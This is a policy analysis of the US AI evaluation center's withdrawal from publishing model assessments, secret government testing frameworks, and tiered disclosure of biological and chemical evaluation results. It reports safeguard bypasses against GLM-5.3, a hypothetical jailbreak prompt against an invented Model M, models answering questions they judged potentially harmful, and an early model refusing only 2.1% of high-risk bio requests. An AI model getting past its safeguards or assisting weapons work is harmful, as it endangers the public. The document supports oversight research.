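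Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the center published its assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September. Twelve days later, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, a government assessment of the same model was useful to readers.

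### Whether the center had stopped publishing

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research," in an article carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Taken literally, this is wrong, because the center had published three evaluations since the June instruction. Later in the article, the AP said more narrowly that the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. When the article appeared, the center had not posted an evaluation for seven weeks.

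The center kept publishing guidance on methods as well. Under its new name, it published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, possibly after the AP article. It also released a draft guide to measuring "uplift," the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a task. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

The halt seems to have applied mainly to American models, but its effect is hard to measure because the center was not publishing reports devoted to them anyway. The halt may have blocked planned reports, but nobody has publicly described one.

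American models still appeared in the reports as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for three of them by name, including Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had prompted the government's new testing system. Each model's score is the percentage of tasks it completed or goals it achieved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
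| ExploitBench | Building attacks on browser code | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

Five weeks after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing reports, the center released the hacking scores of America's most sensitive commercial models. In those scores, GPT-5.5, which the public could use, beat Mythos Preview at one kind of hacking. Both models had some safeguards switched off for these tests.

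Six days later, CAISI was less specific. Its Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI gave average results for the leading American models as a group, without naming them. Neither institute explained why. UK AISI had also avoided naming models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the change may reflect its usual practice rather than an American order.

Company documents did not replace the center's public reports. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had described flaws that the American testers found in their products. By July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found nothing, or the companies may have left its findings out.

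The lack of public results mattered most when the government acted against American models. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led to the takedown of Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the center itself seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence supported the controls.

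### Objections from Congress and researchers

By 10 June, the reported instruction had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess advanced AI, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of both parties later wrote to the administration asking for different things.

In a letter on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The letter appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*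 (2026).

Budd argued more from competition with China than from public accountability. He praised the NSA's expertise, accepted its role in testing and wanted it to work with the center. The center published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after his letter, which gave him part of what he wanted, but nothing shows that the letter led to the report.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He complained that the center had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate."

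The center's reports support Khanna's complaint. The 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking both included results on Party talking points, and NIST had presented DeepSeek's censorship as a possible risk to national security. The long GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking.

The June instruction does not explain this omission well. A model's answers about Chinese history would not help anyone attack a computer, and the hacking results that the center did publish are more sensitive. The center may have shifted its small staff to hacking tests after Mythos, or run the political tests and kept the results private. Khanna asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a 1 September deadline for answering this and three other questions.

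He also asked Lutnick to justify the reported ban on publishing the center's assessments, the deletion of the May announcement and the departure of two directors. No public reply to either letter is known. When the AP asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions but pointed to a new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

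Researchers outside government worried more about the center's weakness than about any single missing report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what the British institute does, because the leading AI companies are American. Transformer wrote that the center "isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined." The center was still testing models, and its technical staff, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano, had a strong reputation, but no company or agency had to act on their findings.

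Publication is especially important for the center because it has no legal powers. A regulator can order a company to fix a dangerous product even if the public never hears of it, but the center has to persuade people, and it can persuade only those who see its results.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have not published a full argument for keeping test results secret, but the history of Mythos provides a good one. The defenders Anthropic trusted with the model in April found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. By late September GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build complete attacks by itself. A detailed government report on how Mythos carried out its attacks could have shortened the defenders' head start of about five months.

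Secrecy can also improve the tests, because it lets the NSA use software flaws that only the government knows about, or techniques that foreign spies use.

Companies may also cooperate more if they trust the government to keep results private. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump directed the agencies in June to form closer partnerships with the companies. A company might avoid such a partnership if it expects the government to publish its weaknesses.

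These are good reasons to withhold details and to delay some results until defenders have had time to act, but weaker reasons to withhold results indefinitely. A five-month head start justifies a delay of roughly five months. The British institute published its findings on Mythos within days of Anthropic's announcement, and the American center published the model's scores in July. Nobody has shown that either publication helped an attacker.

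The argument for secrecy is weakest for the rules of the testing system, such as how companies join and what the government promises them. Officials could publish most of these rules without revealing how to attack anything.

### A testing program with unpublished rules

The administration also withheld the text of the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it in September. Trump's order had called for classifying only the hacking test.

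Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with companies on safety measures kept secret from the public. Members of Congress criticized its approach as "ad-hoc." The companies were also suggesting ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. A private safety agreement between the government and its suppliers needs more outside scrutiny than an ordinary test, because both sides have a commercial interest in it.

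The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and, after a lawsuit, reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office nevertheless wrote that it would not produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is better evidence of a policy of secrecy than the instruction reported in June, because it comes from an official letter rather than anonymous sources.

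The NSA took a key role in the program. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The center had named its partners in the announcement it later deleted.

The wish for access to "all" models sounds broader than Trump's order, which provides for early government access to models above a secret threshold. But the agency may need to examine many models to decide which are above that threshold.

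The center may have kept its place in the testing. Transformer wrote in July that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion. Unlike the NSA, it also had a record of publishing reports that outsiders could examine. If the NSA leads the tests and the center only supplies staff and methods, outsiders will learn little from that record about the government's most important findings.

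### A third leader and a new name

Fall resigned in July, about three months after taking over from Collin Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting director. In November the center still had no permanent leader. Khanna called Fall's departure a resignation in one part of his letter, but wrote in another that press reports indicated the White House had ousted him. The AP reported only that Fall resigned.

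On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." The center therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 30 September NIST had also retitled its overview page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).

Unlike Lutnick's renaming in 2025, this one did not come with a new list of tasks. The name still includes neither "safety" nor "security." The renaming is weak evidence of a change in the center's purpose, since agencies across the government had to adopt the same term.

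Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The administration left the cybersecurity agency CISA out of public discussions of the task force, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. In June, Trump had told CISA and two other agencies to design the classified test.

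Two former officials told the AP that, under a recent change, the center's staff were to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. The center formally remained part of NIST, but the informal reporting line could affect its independence more than its name does.

Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for the use of science in policy, told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy for the public's benefit. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

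Neither group has much evidence yet. Nobody has identified a finding that the White House changed, and the most detailed recent report, on GLM-5.2, came out before the new arrangement. But an informal line to the White House makes interference hard to detect, because if an official asks for a change in a meeting, there may be no written order for Congress or a court to examine. The center's staff also have less protection than they would if Congress had set out their duties in law.

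### Money and staff compared with Britain

Published comparisons of the US center's budget with the British institute's differ, mostly because they count the center's funding differently. The AP put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer put it at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

The extra $5 million in Transformer's figure comes from a loan. Congress had given the center $10 million for the year, which matches the AP's figure. The center had also received a $10 million loan to spend over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, and Transformer counted half of it in the year's budget. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, about $80 million from the AP's and a little under $90 million from Transformer's.

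The AP's figure better reflects the funding the center can rely on each year, while Transformer's is closer to what it could spend in 2026. By either figure, the British institute has several times as much money, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller.

The difference in staff is smaller than the difference in budget. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many people, so it had nearly twice as much money per employee. Part of the British budget pays for grants to outside researchers, so the gap in testing effort is smaller than the gap in budget. The American center can also use staff and equipment from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. None of these figures includes what the NSA spends on testing models.

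Funding affects what the public learns, because a small staff has to choose between running tests and writing them up. But a lack of funding cannot explain the missing reports on American models, because the center wrote 21 pages about GLM-5.2, and its predecessor published long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

In late June, a House committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A congressional spending rule stopped members from adding more. The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that some members had considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense.

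Supporters of these moves argue that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business can conflict with safety. The Energy and Defense departments have more expertise in weapons, but they handle far more classified work. Moving the center there could therefore reduce the commercial pressure against publishing its work but increase the pressure to classify it.

### Outside auditors by the end of December

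The administration's other new plan is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump asked leading AI developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under it. In November the AP noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

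Auditors could provide some of the information the public lost when the center stopped reporting on American models, but only if they publish their findings. They would also depend on the companies for access and payment, which would give them a reason to be lenient that government testers do not have.

A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would address part of this problem by having the center license and oversee the auditors. The draft, which Transformer described in July, would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorize $100 million for it. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

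## Biological and chemical findings: what can be published, and to whom

Secrecy is easier to defend for biological and chemical findings than for most of the institutes' other findings. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of learning of it, but developing a vaccine or an antidote takes far longer, and an institute cannot take back a dangerous detail once it is published. But most of the danger lies in a few parts of an evaluation, and much of the rest would be almost useless to an attacker.

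### What an evaluation produces

Most evaluations begin with questions about science or laboratory work. Testers grade the model's answers and compare the scores with those of human specialists. In longer tasks, the model writes a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, and experts judge whether it would work. The most expensive kind of test is a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define this as a study that measures how AI changes people's performance, usually by randomly assigning some of them to use AI.

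| Product | Benefit of publishing it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Others can judge whether they are relevant and hard enough | They show which steps matter to an attacker, and developers can train models on them |
| Model's answers | Others can check the grading | Some contain dangerous instructions |
| Scores | The public learns how capable a product is | They point attackers to the most useful model |
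| Expert judgments | Readers see why an answer passed and where experts disagreed | An explanation of an error can serve as a correction |
| Comparisons of people with and without AI | They give the best evidence of whether AI changes what people can do | They may advertise a form of misuse, and the transcripts may contain working advice |

Scores are the safest of these to publish because a percentage contains no instructions. Their main danger is an "attention hazard," in which publishing them draws people's attention to a kind of misuse they had not considered. Expert judgments are riskier than they look, since a reviewer's explanation of why a protocol would fail also shows how to fix it.

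Researchers outside government have published uplift results without including instructions for causing harm. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them. An uplift study can therefore understate what a more skilled user could do.

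### What the two governments have released

The AI Security Institute published pooled results for biology and chemistry in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each field. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than them, which works out to about 61% correct.

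The institute also graded protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant an essential component was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked a selection of them in a laboratory. The best systems did up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. The systems still could not design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

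The institute withheld the models' names and the details of high-risk tasks, but readers can follow the overall trend without them. In a study of non-experts writing a virology protocol, those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people using only the internet. The institute did not give the two groups' success rates alongside this figure, which is a more important omission.

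Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the same odds ratio can describe very different levels of danger. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a success rate of about 54% with AI. If only 2% had succeeded, it would imply about 9%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely," which is roughly right only if success without AI was rare. Publishing both groups' success rates would have resolved the ambiguity without helping an attacker. It would also have served the aim stated in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), to give "a clear, authoritative picture" of what AI can do.

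According to Transformer, the institute's internal studies found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks," which involve hands-on work with real materials. This is the institute's most worrying claim and the one with the least public evidence. The institute said it hoped to release more of this research.

The US center has published even less, although it has tested the chemical and biological abilities of OpenAI's models. NIST lists no announcement of a center report devoted to chemical or biological misuse. The center's reports on Chinese models include scores on a public test of advanced science, but that test was not designed to measure help with weapons.

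Companies' own reports fill the gap unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting such tests. Each company included useful details that the other two left out.

### One evaluation, four audiences

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same result. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposes a version for biology. The public would see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. "Trusted networks" of officials, researchers and other developers would also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat.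 Only those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer or national security agencies, would see exact weaknesses and private question sets.

In an invented example, a government institute tests Model M, which its developer has not yet released. The model answers 62% of 300 private biology questions correctly, compared with 40% for specialists. The institute then asks 100 people without laboratory experience to plan a procedure that has legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. It randomly assigns 50 to use Model M and 50 to use only the internet. Experts, who do not know which group wrote each plan, judge 24 of the Model M group's plans feasible and 10 of the internet group's. A tester also finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

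| | Public | Vetted researchers | Developer | Cleared officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Type and size of each test, general field, participants' background | Full method, without the procedure's name | Full method, without the procedure's name | Full method and the threat it stands for |
| Questions | One harmless example | A redacted sample | A redacted sample | The full set, if their task requires it |
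| Scores | 62% against 40%; 24 plans against 10 | Scores by topic and by grader | Scores by topic | All scores, with an assessment of the threat |
| Plans and transcripts | None | Redacted copies, on the institute's computers | Extracts that show its safeguards failing | Full copies, if their task requires them |
| The prompt | After the repair, the fact that it existed | After the repair, the type of attack | The exact wording, at once | The exact wording, if they have to act on it |
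| Model's name | After the repair | In confidence | Already known | Included |

The forum would let developers see private question sets, but the institute in this example holds most of its questions back because a developer could train the next model on them. The forum also suggests a fixed time limit, such as 12 months, as an alternative to waiting for a repair before sharing a weakness more widely. Without such a limit, a company could keep a result private by never fixing the problem.

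The public version gives enough information to calculate that 48% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 20% of the other group. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the study is good evidence that Model M helps but poor evidence of how much.

Vetted researchers, who see redacted plans, can tell whether the "feasible" plans would have worked, but the public cannot. Suppose they find that the graders passed seven of the AI group's plans that were fluently written but lacked an essential step. The AI group would then have 17 feasible plans against the other group's 10, a difference of 14 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17, and the study would no longer clearly show that the model helps. The institute can publish that correction without releasing any plans.

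Some experts cited by the forum argue that evaluators should disclose more when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a finding contains less hazardous information, and outsiders need to be able to check it because others may rely on it when deciding to release the model.

### What need-to-know costs

Need-to-know rules apply even to cleared biologists. They limit leaks, but they also limit how many people can spot mistakes, which are still common in the field. The US center wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge." Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about what can make an uplift study's results invalid. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who had spent about 15 years in and around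 biodefense, examined how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real danger.

A 2025 laboratory study by Active Site found that AI helped novices less than some people had feared. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, read the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, which the success rates alone could not have shown. If practice is the main barrier, better models will help novices only slowly, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the danger grows as the advice improves. The researchers found that newer models did give more accurate advice.

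Clearance rules also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their competence. The UK institute reserved its post leading biology and chemistry for British nationals with top-level vetting, and the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens. A foreign virologist at an American university may be unable to review a test even if they know more about the procedure than anyone on the cleared team. The group of cleared specialists is small, and many of them work for the agencies whose tests they would be checking.

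Secrecy can also keep a weak test in use. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer give evaluators useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which researchers think matter more to real risks. An agency might discover the same problem in its own secret benchmark, but if it didn't, no outsider could point it out. The error could hide a dangerous ability or lead a developer to block harmless questions from students and doctors.

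*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) raises a related objection to the secret hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Hickok, who heads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The order does not cover biology, but a classified biology test on the same terms would have the same gaps.

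Security officials have said little in public to answer these objections directly, but some replies follow from their general position. One is that a list of biology questions could show adversaries which routes to a weapon worry officials and which they have overlooked. Hickok accepts that classifying a benchmark similarly stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

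Officials can also say that secret work is reviewed. The TRAINS Taskforce gives the US center access to ten national laboratories, where scientists with security clearances can check one another's work. Before its renaming, the UK institute argued that state testers can use sensitive information that outsiders lack, which may make a secret test better than a public one.

The last argument for withholding findings is the severity of the threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. McCallum was describing the threat, not defending secrecy, but an official who takes it seriously will prefer to withhold too much, because an agency can release a withheld finding later but cannot recall a published one.

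These replies make a persuasive case for withholding questions, answers and detailed expert comments, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of participants, the success rate in each group, how often graders disagreed, or the fact that testers dropped a benchmark because it had become too easy. Internal review works best when the reviewers do not report to the people who ran the test, and outsiders cannot see whether they do.

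### DualChem

The US center's main public contribution in chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark released by the company Scale AI on 28 October 2026. Scale developed it under a research agreement it signed with the center in February 2025. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Specialists from the center and other agencies helped set the scope and question categories.

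DualChem has 600 questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level expertise checked them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it.

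The most useful finding is that models often answered questions even when they recognized that the questions could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Developers can use these results to improve safeguards, and publishing them doesn't teach attackers any chemistry.

Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the test, Fenkell told FedScoop. Outsiders can read how Scale designed the benchmark and compare the models' published results, but they cannot rerun it or judge whether the questions are realistic. An independent check would be more valuable because Scale sells testing services to both private companies and governments. DualChem does not include the center's findings from its own chemical tests of unreleased models.

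### The OpenMined agreement

The US center's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops free software for working with confidential data, could eventually let outsiders check results without seeing the underlying material. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement on 27 March. The two organizations will research ways to test AI while keeping the data, model or benchmark confidential to protect trade secrets, personal data or national security. The agreement is for research on methods and does not open the center's biology or chemistry tests to anyone. The only specific uses NIST mentions are measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity.

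OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyze non-public data without seeing it, according to ExecutiveGov. In a typical project, the data's owner keeps the real data and gives the researcher artificial data with the same structure. The researcher uses the artificial data to write a program and sends it to the owner, who reviews it, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

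For Model M, a foreign statistician without clearance could use such a system to confirm the counts of 24 and 10, recalculate the margin of error and measure how often the graders agreed. The statistician could not discover that seven fluent plans lacked an essential step, because that scientific judgment requires reading the plans. The statistician would also have to trust that the institute had run the program on the real results.

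The center has asked for public comments on its draft guide to uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). Biologists of any nationality can criticize a published method without seeing sensitive results, but they cannot tell whether the center followed it in a particular test.

### Two proposals for outside assessors

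The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to Executive Order 14409, which created the secret hacking test. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

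These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The public could check whether a trusted partner met the published criteria, but not whether the secret test was any good. The proposal concerns hacking, so Congress or the president would have to extend it to cover biology.

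The Federation of American Scientists' other plan, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), covers AI testing more broadly. Developers now test their own models or choose who does. Under the plan, a federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would have less reason to be lenient because they would not depend on the developer for their next contract.

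Outsiders could check that an auditor was accredited and that the developer had not chosen the auditor, but they could check the findings only if the clearinghouse also had rules on publication. For biology, those rules would have to settle the same questions about tiers that the Frontier Model Forum tried to answer. A developer with something to hide could also stay out, because the fees are voluntary.

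### Managed access

Under managed access, someone checks a researcher's identity and purpose, then shows them sensitive material on agreed conditions. Foreign and uncleared biologists can be given access this way, which classification generally does not allow. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier is similar, but the forum does not explain how a researcher would become "trusted," who would decide, or how someone could appeal a refusal. If developers alone chose the reviewers, they could leave out their strongest critics. A workable scheme would need published admission rules and a right for reviewers to publish their conclusions after removing hazardous details.

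Work by the nonprofit SecureBio shows how much a careful tester can publish about a named product. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before the model's public release on 17 November. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, including to a version without the biological safeguards.

The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It did worse than earlier models on some other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that the model was not a distinct step up in biological ability.

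OpenAI's products have an outer layer of software that blocks dangerous requests, and the model should also refuse them by itself. SecureBio also found that, with the outer layer switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests on one high-risk test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all throughout.

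SecureBio published the scores, the flaw and the repair on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release. It also published a technical report on its methods and limitations. In 2024, the UK institute had withheld all its biology scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A government's tests may contain secret information that SecureBio's do not. That would justify withholding some of the results, but not those from tests built without secrets.

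Readers of SecureBio's report can learn how the model performed, what went wrong and whether the developer responded. They have to trust that SecureBio's private questions are sound. SecureBio could test the unreleased model only because OpenAI agreed to provide it.
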